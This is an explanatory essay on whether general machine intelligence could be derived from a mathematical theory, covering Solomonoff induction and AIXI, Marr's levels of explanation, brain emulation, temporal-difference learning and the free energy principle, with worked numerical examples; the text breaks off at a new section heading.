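# Could a mathematical theory of intelligence produce general machine intelligence?

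## What does it mean to derive machine intelligence from mathematics?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that otherwise take a human or animal mind. Most AI engineers build a system, test it and keep what helps. A smaller group of researchers takes a theory-first approach. They try to state mathematically what intelligence is, and then to derive a program (a finite list of exact instructions that a machine can follow) from that statement. Their goal is general machine intelligence, meaning a machine that does well across a wide range of tasks, including ones its makers did not foresee. Even an excellent chess program does not qualify if it can only play chess.

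Arguments for the approach usually conflate three claims. The first is that intelligence has a theory short enough to write on a page. The second is that people can derive a working program from that theory. The third and boldest is that this program would outdo many human experts working together. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the others, so it helps to evaluate them separately.

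### From the Dartmouth conjecture to an equation

The idea that intelligence could be described exactly is as old as the name "artificial intelligence". In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a 1956 summer study based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence, including learning, can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to imitate it. This is much weaker than claiming that intelligence has a compact theory, since a separate, unrelated description of each feature would satisfy it. They thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs, more than a lack of machine capacity. They also noted that a machine can solve any problem whose answers it can check by trying every possible answer in order. This method is inefficient, but they argued that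 ruling it out properly would require a theory of how complex a calculation is.

One of the participants, Ray Solomonoff, stayed for the whole summer, according to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*. In the 1960s he published a general method of prediction, now known as Solomonoff induction, that treats every program as a possible explanation of the data and gives more weight to shorter programs. Marcus Hutter later combined this method with a rule for choosing actions and called the resulting ideal agent AIXI.

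Hutter (2003) argued in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that even unlimited computing power would not make the problem of AI trivial. Perfect chess would become easy because its rules define winning exactly, but driving a car or surviving in the wild would not, because nobody has yet defined those problems precisely. On this view, AI still lacks a precise definition of the problem. Ten years later, Hutter made the case to the general public in *To create a super-intelligent machine, start with an equation*, published in The Conversation. The article defines intelligence as an agent's ability to "achieve goals or succeed in a wide range of environments" and presents AIXI as the equation that makes this definition exact.

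Many well-defined quantities are not computable, meaning that no program can work them out and then finish. For example, every program either stops eventually or runs forever, but no single program can determine which for all of them. Hutter's equation has the same limitation, because it defines the best action exactly but no program can compute that action.

### What each branch of mathematics supplies

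Suppose a coin has landed heads 7 times in 10 throws, and somebody offers a bet that costs 0.60 and pays 1 if the next throw lands heads. Deciding whether to take even this simple bet requires most of the tools of a mathematical theory of intelligence.

Statistics supplies the prediction. Let p be the coin's unknown chance of heads. Before the first throw, the learner needs a prior, which is the probability, or weight, it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. An even prior treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After each throw, the learner multiplies the weight on each value of p by the probability of the result under that value. After seven heads and three tails, the weight on each value is proportional to p⁷(1−p)³, so a bias of 0.7 is about 2.3 times as plausible as a fair coin. To predict the chance of heads on the next throw, the learner averages all values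 of p using these weights, which gives (7+1)/(10+2), or 8/12. Statisticians call this weighted average over hypotheses a Bayesian mixture.

The answer is 0.67 rather than 0.70 because of the prior, and a stronger prior would have moved it further from 0.70. A learner that had already seen the same coin land heads in 100 of 200 throws would put the chance of heads at 108/212, about 0.51, after the same ten new throws. Those ten throws alone cannot show which starting point is better. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. It includes the prior and the assumption that the coin has a fixed p. A learner that considered only hypotheses with a fixed p would never detect that a coin strictly alternated between heads and tails.

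Log loss is one way to score such predictions. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the actual outcome, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. If the learner gives heads a probability of 8/12, its loss is 0.58 bits when heads comes up and 1.58 bits when tails does. With a probability of one half, the loss is 1 bit either way. If an outcome occurs that the learner gave a probability of zero, the loss is infinite.

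Decision theory gives a rule for choosing an action based on the prediction. Expected reward is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. Here that is 8/12 × 1 − 0.60, or about 0.07, so the bet is worth taking. For the learner with the stubborn prior, the same bet loses about 0.09 on average, so the choice of prior determines whether to bet. Most tasks, unlike a single bet, also require planning. In Hutter's general set-up, an agent repeatedly acts and receives an observation and a numerical reward, and its task is to maximise the expected total reward over its lifetime. An action that brings no reward now, such as throwing the coin a few more times before betting, can then increase the total reward through what the agent learns.

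Calculus gives a way to improve a guess step by step. Take the score 7 log p + 3 log(1−p), with natural logarithms, which is the logarithm of the probability of the ten throws under a given p. Its slope is 7/p − 3/(1−p). At p = 0.5 the slope is 14 − 6 = 8, so the learner should raise p. If the learner changes p by one hundredth of the slope at each step, p goes to 0.58, then 0.63, then 0.66, and settles at 0.7, where the slope is zero. Raising this score is the same as lowering log loss, which falls from a total of 10 bits over the ten throws at p = 0.5 to about 8.8 bits at p = 0.7. Engineers train today's large language models in much the same way, but they adjust billions of numbers instead of one.

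The two methods disagree slightly, 0.7 against 8/12, because the climb finds the single best-fitting value while the mixture averages over all values. The gap is wide when there is little data. After one throw that lands heads, the best-fitting p is 1, which rules out tails, while the mixture gives heads a probability of 2/3.

The coin problem is easy because a person has already chosen the hypotheses, the prior and the payoffs. A theory of general intelligence has to explain where these come from when nobody knows the task in advance, which is much harder than the arithmetic above.

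### How the claims come apart

Researchers disagree about whether a compact theory of intelligence exists. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a "clean and nearly parameter-free description of general intelligence". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor on which the related mathematical definition of intelligence rests. Occam's razor is the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data, so in the coin example this is a disagreement about the prior. *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021), a paper on brain-inspired AI, holds that there is no single theory on which all of intelligence can be built. That seems a fair description of what the field agreed on in 2021, but it does not show that such a theory is impossible.

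Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) propose another candidate theory in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*. They start from the fact that predictable data fill only a thin slice of the space of all possible data, and they treat learning as the search for that slice. They offer this as a first attempt at a mathematical theory of intelligence, limited to knowledge gained from experience. They leave open the problem of how people create new mathematics and science.

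Even a correct mathematical theory of intelligence might not lead to a usable program. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) says that AIXI is well understood mathematically but that practical algorithms that scale are "elusive". It compares this to thermodynamics, which does not immediately yield a recipe for a modern combustion engine. This assessment carries some weight because Hutter, who proposed AIXI, co-wrote the paper.

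A derived program can also be weak. By 2013, Hutter's group had built approximations of AIXI that learned Pac-Man, tic-tac-toe and a simplified form of poker without being told the rules. Hutter was pleased by the variety but said the work was at a "toy stage". Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard for superintelligence. Their machine must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it must do so perhaps ten times faster, across virtually all fields. Learning several games from scratch is evidence of generality, but it is very little evidence that a program could beat a whole research field.

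Finally, machines might surpass experts without being based on a compact theory. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, expected theory to come first. The essay's first milestone is a general theory of problem solving, followed by a machine near human level in chosen fields such as mathematics, then one that matches the whole community of computer scientists, and then one many times as capable. Solomonoff called the theory the critical bottleneck and estimated that it would take between 1 and 50 years. But Solomonoff conceded that something "superficially like" the human-level machine might arrive without a theory, for example from a large collection of expert systems, which are programs that each encode specialists' knowledge of one field.

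Genewein and colleagues go further and allow that superintelligence may come before anyone has unified the theory. They judge that universal AI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. Modern AI has still produced results such as a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. So successful machines would not by themselves vindicate the theory. Only deriving a program strictly requires a compact theory, since there would otherwise be nothing to derive it from.

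### Deriving, copying, and trial and error

Deriving a program from a theory is one of three broad routes to an intelligent machine. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), Ben Goertzel places it at one extreme of the ways researchers have combined theory with experiment. In its pure form, researchers start with a theory, derive the design from it, and use experiments only to check the result.

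Copying the brain requires less theory than deriving intelligence from mathematics. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) divides whole brain emulation into three steps: scan a brain, translate the scan into a model, and run the model as a simulation. It quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says this route "relies less on theoretical insight and more on technological capability".

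By September 2026, researchers had released a wiring map of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system, but nobody had uploaded a fly. The map covers over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Hobbyists soon had it "playing" video games, but Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations with traceable source code did not run the full loop from sensing to movement.

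Lifelike behaviour is a poor test of whether a copy is faithful. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's neural wiring to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to convert the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the hybrid walked like a real fly.

Either people or machines can do the trial and error. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, describes the manual approach as the dominant one in machine learning: researchers discover building blocks one at a time, in the hope that some group will eventually work out how to combine dozens or hundreds of them. Clune prefers to automate the search, with algorithms that learn the network's structure, its learning rule and its training environments. The main argument for this is that evolution, a very simple procedure that doesn't depend on any understanding of intelligence, has already produced the human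 mind, though it took more computation than anyone could run today.

Clune also thinks it unrealistic to define intelligence and then optimise for it. Philosophers and scientists have failed for centuries to agree on a definition, and even a good one might be useless as a guide. If someone bred bacteria for their performance on IQ tests, every bacterium would fail equally, so the scores would not show which to keep. Worse, selecting for higher scores can lead to a dead end. The microwave oven came out of work on radar, and rewarding engineers for heating food faster would probably not have produced it.

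This objection applies to searching for intelligence with a score as the guide, not to deriving it directly. If researchers could work out from a theory which program to write, they would not need to search for one. But the ideal program cannot run, and anyone who tries to approach it by gradually improving a weaker one is searching again and faces all the difficulties that Clune describes.

In practice the routes mix. Clune allows that AIXI could in principle take over the learning parts of an automated search if major advances made it computationally tractable, but someone would still have to supply the environments to learn in. Buchanan and colleagues call current practice "largely inductive and trial-and-error" and see their own deductive method as complementing it. In much of their book, they start from a principle of compression, derive network designs that engineers had already found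 by experiment, and then use the derivation to propose simpler ones.

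## Why start from mathematics and not from brains or behaviour?

Supporters of the theory-first approach argue that observations of brains and behaviour are hard to interpret until someone knows what the system is computing. The best-known version of this argument comes from the vision scientist David Marr. It responds to the natural idea of starting by examining the parts of a brain, or by watching how people and animals behave, because until recently brains were the only working examples of general intelligence available to study.

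### Three levels of explanation

In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, Marr argued that understanding any machine that processes information requires three levels of explanation. For a cash register, the top level is what it computes and why. It adds because addition matches what shoppers expect from a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. The middle level is the procedure, which covers how the machine represents numbers and the steps it follows, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware, which can differ even when the procedure is the same, since a child with a pencil can follow the same steps as a machine full of transistors.

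This is a small example of the theory-first approach, in which someone states the conditions, derives the operation from them, and only then looks for a procedure and a machine. It also shows how easily a formal statement can leave something out. Strictly, the four conditions don't define addition, although Marr thought they did. Taking the cube root of the sum of the cubes also satisfies all four, and under that rule items priced at 3 and 4 would cost about 4.5 together. Ruling it out takes a further condition, for instance that two identical items cost twice as much as one.

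Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to "trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers". He argued that we have to understand aerodynamics first, because it explains why feathers and wings have the shapes they do.

Marr did leave a role for observing behaviour. Marr and Tomaso Poggio wrote two procedures for working out depth from the images in two eyes. Experiments on what people see counted against the first and favoured the second. Different procedures fail in different ways when the task gets hard, so such experiments can distinguish between them. But somebody had to propose the procedures first, and the theory of what they should compute stayed the same.

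The most awkward evidence against Marr comes from his own research programme. The neuroscientist Jonathan Pillow used to teach the three levels and later turned against them. Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, accepts that starting from the computation works for easy problems. In 1948, for example, Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit for locating a sound from its arrival times at the two ears, long before anyone had evidence that such circuits exist. For recognising objects, Marr's approach led to dead ends, and networks that learn from large datasets overtook it. Pillow thinks this happened because it's difficult even to state what object recognition computes. Neuroscientists also found things in brain recordings that no analysis of the problem had led them to expect, such as grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves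 around. Even the number of levels is somewhat arbitrary. Marr had four in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), and Poggio later proposed seven.

I think Pillow's point about hard problems is the serious one for general machine intelligence, which is surely harder to specify than object recognition.

 Marr's method needs a precise statement of the task, and Hutter's claim is that AIXI supplies one.

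### Building what nobody understands

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, used the flight analogy against engineers who hoped to build intelligence without understanding it. *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008) lists some of their plans. One was to buy a computer that matches the brain's operations per second and run the best available neural network on it. Others were to wait for the Internet to become complex enough, to type in a vast number of common-sense facts, to duplicate a human brain part by part, or to rerun evolution.

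Yudkowsky conceded that duplicating the brain and rerunning evolution would both work eventually, though evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. He objected partly because progress without insight is slow and hopes of success are usually unjustified, as the alchemists' hopes were before chemistry. He also argued that people who don't know how their AI works cannot predict that it will do anything good.

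The complaint about difficulty looks wrong in hindsight. Yudkowsky was "emphatically" not using neural networks, which now underlie the strongest AI systems. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, accepts that the field advanced by finding ways to "grow" AIs, while attempts to understand intelligence stagnated for years. The complaint about control still holds, because people can grow a network successfully without learning how it works.

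In *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) expect the first principles of neuroscience to be much harder to find than those of AI. They therefore start with a mathematical theory of thinking and perception, whether or not human brains work that way. From it they derive "slow thinking", in which a language model writes hidden reasoning before it answers. Engineers had already built such models, so the derivation is weaker evidence for the theory than a successful new design would be.

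### Treating a chip as a brain

Near the end of *Vision* (1982), Marr called it pointless to explain a fast Fourier transform in terms of the transistors of the computer running it. The transform is a standard procedure for splitting a signal into frequencies. Jonas and Kording (2017) tried something similar in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studying the MOS 6502, a chip from early Apple, Commodore and Atari machines, as if it were an animal's brain.

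Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and all their connections, accurately enough for a simulated copy to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording could therefore read the state of every transistor at every moment and disable any of them. Engineers also know exactly how the chip works, so explanations of it were easy to check.

Neuroscientists often study lesions, meaning damage to one part of a brain, to find out what that part does. Jonas and Kording lesioned the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Lesioning any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, any one of another 200 stopped two, and any one of another 186 stopped just one. Lesioning any of the remaining transistors, about 45% of the total, made no difference.

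Each transistor contributes to some simple function, such as adding binary digits, and a game fails if it happens to depend on that function while starting up. So none of the 186 is a "Donkey Kong transistor", specialised for that game.

The other standard methods misled in similar ways:

- **Tuning:** Some transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel had a particular brightness, although they had no direct role in setting it.
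- **Rhythms:** Average activity in patches of the chip looked much like brain waves, but the rhythms were by-products of the computation.
- **Influence:** A test of whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's correctly found that the registers, which are small memory stores, affect the accumulator, which holds results. In Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.
- **Wiring:** An algorithm that grouped transistors by their connections found several types, but physically the chip has only one.

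Searching for a few patterns behind all the activity worked better. It found the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory, but knowing that a chip has a clock does little to explain how it computes.

Jonas and Kording concluded that better theories would have helped, because someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for them. They also wanted better methods of analysis and experiments that isolate one operation at a time. Their simulation was too slow to play the games for long, so they only saw the chip starting them up. A brain also differs from a chip in many ways. The experiment is strong evidence that complete data don't guarantee understanding, but weaker evidence that observation can't work, since better experiments might have succeeded.

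It also shows that a system can be copied without being understood. The simulated chip ran the games without anyone having to explain how. The simulation's makers could copy the chip from its wiring because they knew exactly what a transistor does.

### A worm and a fly

Biologists don't have that advantage with *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. Researchers published the first map of its nervous system in 1986, after charting 302 neurons and about 5,000 connections by hand, according to Scientific American. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* describes more than 25 years of largely unsuccessful attempts to simulate the worm.

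*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that simulations linking the worm's neurons, body and surroundings now reproduce basic behaviours. It distinguishes this from emulation, which has to produce the behaviour through the same internal dynamics as the animal. Researchers have recorded only about half of the worm's neurons at single-cell resolution. The paper also notes that many electrical properties of the neurons and their connections are unmeasured, that no simulation includes neuropeptides (small signalling molecules), and that current models cover only seconds of activity.

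OpenWorm, an open project to simulate the worm *C. elegans*, lists a working model with 302 identical neurons and 95 muscles. Forty years after the worm's nervous system was first mapped, the project's design document, *Neural Circuit Architecture and Multi-Level Framework* (2026), still sets matching laboratory measurements of the worm's crawling to within 15% as a goal.

The worm's wiring may not even be especially good for general computation. *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework* (Nichele, 2026) used maps of the wiring as fixed networks and trained only a small module to read their output. Randomised networks of the same size often did better. The results depended heavily on the set-up, though, and wiring that serves a worm very well could still do badly on such benchmarks.

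Much of what's missing in the worm's case is data, so the worm is weaker evidence than the chip that observation without theory fails, though people often cite it as proof. A mathematical theory of intelligence wouldn't specify how quickly a particular worm neuron responds.

A result from October 2026 makes copying brains look more promising. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer et al., 2026) describes a network of 172,433 simulated neurons built from the wiring of one adult fly. Without any training, the network steered a simulated body around obstacles to 95% of 32 odour sources. When the researchers shuffled which neurons connect to which, while keeping each neuron's number of connections the same, it reached only 18%. When they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off, the body reached 2%. So the behaviour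 needed both the real wiring and feedback from the senses.

The copy is only partly faithful. Minnick and colleagues wrote the rules that link the network to the body, and only 7 of the 15 known pathways they tested passed in full. An odour activated 68% of the cells in one learning centre, against 5–10% in a real fly, until they weakened one class of connections. Still, a wiring map produced navigation without anyone first having a theory of it.

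### The case for starting from brains

The simplest argument for studying brains is that the human brain shows a physical object can be generally intelligent while running on about 20 watts. AIXI doesn't show that general intelligence is physically possible, because no computer can run it.

Demis Hassabis and three colleagues made the fuller case in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* in 2017. They argued that brains can suggest new algorithms and validate existing ones. If the brain turns out to use a method engineers already have, that method is more likely to be a useful part of a general system. They were mainly interested in Marr's top two levels and treated biological plausibility as a guide, not a requirement, so they weren't asking engineers to copy neurons.

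One of their examples is experience replay. When a rat rests, its hippocampus replays patterns of activity from recent journeys. DeepMind's Atari-playing program similarly stored past moments of play and learned from them repeatedly. But Long-Ji Lin had already used experience replay in machine learning in 1992, before the best-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats.

Convolutional networks, which transformed image recognition, are a better example of inspiration from the brain. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some cells in the cat's visual cortex respond to edges at a particular angle and place, while others respond to edges at a particular angle across a range of places. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers modelled on these two kinds of cell. At the end of the 1980s, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained related networks to read handwritten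 digits, using calculus to adjust the connections.

Studies of cat vision supplied a useful inductive bias, the assumption that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting elsewhere. This greatly reduces how much a network has to learn. Connecting every pixel of a 100-by-100 image to every unit in a layer of the same size takes 100 million adjustable numbers. If all the units share one 3-by-3 filter, the layer needs only nine. A mathematician could have reached the same design by noticing that moving an object across a picture doesn't change what it is, but the biology came first.

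Brains and artificial networks have since diverged. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the historian Matthew Cobb says that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". This limits how much engineers can learn by copying the brain's details, but earlier work on artificial networks did draw on the brain.

### Learning from the next prediction

Temporal-difference learning is a good test of both sides, because psychology, mathematics and neuroscience all contributed to it. Suppose that a monkey hears a tone, waits, and then gets a drop of juice. A learner keeps a guess, for each moment, of how much reward is still to come. It could wait until the end of the trial to correct its guesses, but the temporal-difference rule uses each new guess to correct the one before:

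error = reward + next guess − current guess

The learner then moves the current guess by some fraction of the error. Most versions also give later rewards less weight, but this example leaves that out.

Suppose the fraction is one half, the juice is worth 1 and all guesses start at 0. On the first trial the juice produces an error of 1, so the guess for the waiting period rises to 0.5. On the second trial, moving from the tone to the wait produces an error of 0.5 before any juice arrives, and the guess for the tone rises to 0.25. After many trials both guesses are close to 1. The juice then produces almost no error because the learner expects it, while the tone produces an error of about 1 because nothing predicted it. If the juice doesn't come, the error when it was due is about −1.

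Richard Sutton published the general method in 1988, with a proof that under certain conditions the guesses converge on average to the right values. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave in much the same way. At first these neurons fire when the monkey gets juice. After training they fire at the signal that predicts the juice, and if the juice doesn't come, their firing drops at the time it was due.

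This supports Marr, because the mathematics let researchers interpret recordings that would otherwise have been puzzling. The algorithm didn't come from the recordings, and Gerald Tesauro had already used it in a strong backgammon program. But nobody derived it from a definition of intelligence. Sutton and Andrew Barto started from behaviour, developing the algorithm partly as a model of how animals learn and building on a 1972 rule by the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner.

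The match with dopamine may also be incomplete. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued that dopamine release in mice fits a different rule better, one that works backwards from a reward to its likely causes. If they are right, the account of the brain changes, but temporal-difference learning still works in machines.

### The free energy principle

Neuroscience has also produced a mathematical theory with ambitions as broad as AIXI's. Since the mid-2000s the neuroscientist Karl Friston has argued that perception, learning and action all serve to reduce one quantity, called free energy. He starts from the observation that a living thing has to stay within a narrow range of conditions. A fish out of water, for example, is in a very improbable state for a fish and won't survive long.

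Free energy is surprise plus the gap between the creature's current beliefs about the causes of its sensations and the beliefs that Bayes' rule would give. Surprise is the log loss of the creature's model of the world on what it senses. The gap is never negative, so free energy is always at least as large as the surprise.

Suppose an animal hears a rustle. Its model gives wind a prior probability of 3/4 and a mouse 1/4. A rustle has a probability of 1/3 if there is wind and 1 if there is a mouse, so its overall probability is 1/2 and the surprise is 1 bit. If the animal keeps its old beliefs, its free energy is about 1.19 bits. Bayes' rule makes wind and mouse equally likely, and adopting those beliefs lowers free energy to 1 bit. Perception can't lower it further, so the animal has to act to sense something its model makes more probable.

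The mathematics is sound and useful. Machine learning researchers were using the same quantity to train networks in the 1990s. Researchers dispute whether the mathematics explains behaviour. A common objection is that an animal trying to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston and colleagues reply that a hungry animal's model assigns a high probability to being fed, so starving in the dark would be very surprising.

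That reply answers the puzzle, but it leaves a principle that by itself rules out very little. If the model can contain whatever preferences the animal turns out to have, then almost any behaviour reduces free energy under some model. Friston accepts that nobody can falsify the principle and compares it to the principle of least action in physics. Researchers can test specific models built on it, but they have to choose those models using other evidence. Anyone who wants to derive an intelligent program from the principle has the same problem, because it doesn't specify which model of the world the program should start with.

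## What is the most complete mathematical theory of general intelligence?

Unlike the free energy principle, Hutter's theory of AIXI specifies which models of the world a program should start with, namely every one that a computer could run. Genewein and colleagues call it the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. AIXI's limitations have led other researchers to propose alternatives, such as logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. But logical induction covers only belief, while AIXI combines learning, prediction, planning and action in a single definition.

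### Every program is a hypothesis

AIXI predicts by Solomonoff induction, which works like the Bayesian mixture in the coin example but averages over computer programs instead of values of p. A program l bits long gets a prior weight of 2^−l, so each extra bit halves the weight. The learner runs the programs, drops any whose output contradicts the data, and averages the predictions of the rest according to their weights.

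Suppose that only three programs exist and that the data so far are 010101:

| Program | Length | Prior weight | Prediction after 010101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print only 0s | 3 bits | 1/8 | none, already ruled out |
| Alternate 0 and 1 | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 |
| Print 010101, then only 1s | 8 bits | 1/256 | 1 |

At the start, the program that prints only 0s has 78% of the total weight, but the second symbol, a 1, rules it out. The other two programs both fit all six symbols, but the alternating program is 3 bits shorter, which makes it eight times as probable. The learner therefore predicts that the next symbol will be a 0 with probability 8/9 and a 1 with probability 1/9. If it is a 1, that rules out the alternating program too, and the learner predicts 1s from then on.

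A universal machine is a computer that can run any program, like an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory. If someone writes its program by flipping a fair coin for each bit, the chance of getting a particular program of l bits is 2^−l, which is that program's weight. Hutter explains that Solomonoff's prior probability for a string is the chance that this randomly programmed machine's output starts with that string. No program is allowed to be the beginning of a longer one, which stops the weights from adding up to more than 1.

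Some preference of this kind is unavoidable. There are infinitely many programs, so they can't all have the same weight, and a learner that treated all possibilities equally would learn nothing anyway. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of an unknown function whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0, but a cubic formula also fits all three points and turns 0 into 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit the data, and exactly one in 19 of them turns 0 into any given number, so a learner that weighted them all equally would still know nothing about what happens to 0.

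The real sum runs over all programs, not just three. In symbols:

P(x) = the sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over all programs p whose output starts with x

probability that a comes next = P(xa) / P(x)

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. In the toy example, P(010101) is 1/32 + 1/256 and P(0101010) is 1/32, and dividing the second by the first gives 8/9 again.

The shortest program that prints a string adds more to the sum than any other single program. Its length is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion 0s has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A trillion coin flips almost certainly have very high complexity, because no description of them is much shorter than a full list.

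Every continuation has some program that produces it, so the learner never becomes completely certain of anything. As a run of 1s gets longer, the probability of another 1 approaches 1, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) notes, but never reaches it. No computer can calculate the sum exactly.

The method also handles chance, although these programs are all deterministic. Suppose the machine has a 6-bit instruction to copy the rest of its input to its output. Adding 010101 after this instruction makes a 12-bit program that prints 010101, and any other string can be printed the same way. Together, these programs amount to the hypothesis that the data are fair coin flips. No data can contradict this hypothesis, but each new symbol halves its weight, because only one of the two possible next bits matches the data. Its weight after 010101 is 1/4096, and adding it to the toy example lowers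 the probability of a 0 only from 0.889 to 0.886. Irregular data would have ruled out the three patterned programs and left only the coin-flip hypothesis.

Sterkenburg (2026) writes in *Solomonoff induction* that Solomonoff's original 1964 paper wasn't fully rigorous, and that Leonid Levin, a student of Andrey Kolmogorov, made the framework precise a few years later. Most Bayesian philosophers hold that a prior expresses assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others, so no prior is universal. Supporters of Solomonoff induction think their prior is an exception because it assumes only that some program could generate the data, or at least the data's probabilities. Sterkenburg doubts this, partly because the resulting predictor is not a method that anyone could follow.

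### From predictions to actions

To decide what to do, an agent needs to know how much each outcome is worth as well as how likely it is. Suppose an agent has seen 010101, and the only programs left are the alternating one and the one that switches to 1s. It gives the next symbol an 8/9 chance of being 0 and a 1/9 chance of being 1, and it can take one of two free bets. A bet that pays 1 if the next symbol is 0 is worth 8/9 × 1, or 0.89. A bet that pays 5 if the next symbol is 1 is worth 1/9 × 5, or 0.56, so the agent should bet on 0. If the second bet paid more than 8, the agent should bet on 1, even though it would still think 0 was much more likely. At a payment of 10, for example, the second bet would be worth 1.11.

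Unlike these bets, which don't affect the next symbol, most actions affect what happens afterwards. AIXI therefore uses programs that model a whole environment. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and, after each action, prints a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Rewards can be rare. A chess-playing agent might get 1 for winning a game, −1 for losing and 0 after every other move.

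Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the complete agent in one line:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^−ℓ(q)

The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards. The current cycle is k, and the last cycle of the agent's life is m. U is the universal machine, and q is a program that models an environment. The parentheses after each max or Σ show what it ranges over.

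The formula is easiest to understand from right to left. The sum on the far right applies to one complete life that the agent could have, with every action and percept from the first cycle to the last. It adds up the weights of all the programs that would have produced exactly those percepts in response to those actions. The percepts before cycle k have already happened, so a program that gets any of those percepts wrong adds nothing to the sum. AIXI learns only by dropping programs in this way.

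The square brackets contain the total reward that this life brings from now on. Multiplying this total by the weight gives the life's contribution to the average.

The rest of the formula works backwards from the end of the agent's life. For the last cycle, the agent averages over the percepts that might follow each possible action, and takes the action with the highest average. This gives a value to every situation it could be in just before that cycle. The agent then uses those values to do the same for the cycle before, and so on back to the present, where "arg max" returns the best action rather than its value. The weights don't add up to 1, but dividing them all by the same total wouldn't change which action is best.

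Learning and planning are the only mental abilities visible in this formula, which has no separate parts for logic, language or creativity. Hutter expects such abilities to emerge because they help an agent collect reward, but says that most of these claims still need to be proved. Even the question of whether AIXI would learn to reason logically was still open in 2012.

### Exploration without a special rule

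Many learning programs have a built-in rule that makes them try something new now and then, for example by acting at random 10% of the time. AIXI has no such rule, but it explores anyway.

Suppose an agent has two buttons and ten presses left, and two programs fit everything it has seen. In both programs, the left button always gives a reward of 1. The right button always gives 0 in the shorter program and 3 in the other, which is 3 bits longer. The shorter program is eight times as probable, so the expected reward from one press of the right button is 1/9 × 3, or about 0.33, which is less than the 1 from the left button. An agent that maximized only its next reward would never press the right button.

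If the agent had to fix all ten presses in advance, it would still press left every time and get 10. But in AIXI's formula the agent chooses each action after seeing the results of the earlier ones, so it can press right once and then decide. With probability 8/9 it gets nothing, goes back to the left button and ends up with 9. With probability 1/9 it keeps pressing right and ends up with 30. The average is about 11.3, so trying the right button is better than always pressing left. In this example, that is true whenever more than four presses remain.

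One press shows the agent which program is correct, so it then has no reason to experiment further. AIXI explores only when it expects the knowledge to increase its reward. Genewein and colleagues contrast this with methods that reward novelty, which can keep an agent exploring things that are new but useless.

However, the agent's expectations depend on its prior. If the more generous program were 8 bits longer than its rival instead of 3, the odds against it would be 256 to 1, and the agent would need more than 128 presses left before a trial was worthwhile. AIXI can therefore explore without a special rule, but it doesn't always explore enough. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a sufficiently bad prior can stop AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, and that an explicit exploration method can reduce the problem. One such method is Thompson sampling, in which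 the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true.

### From informal definitions to a score

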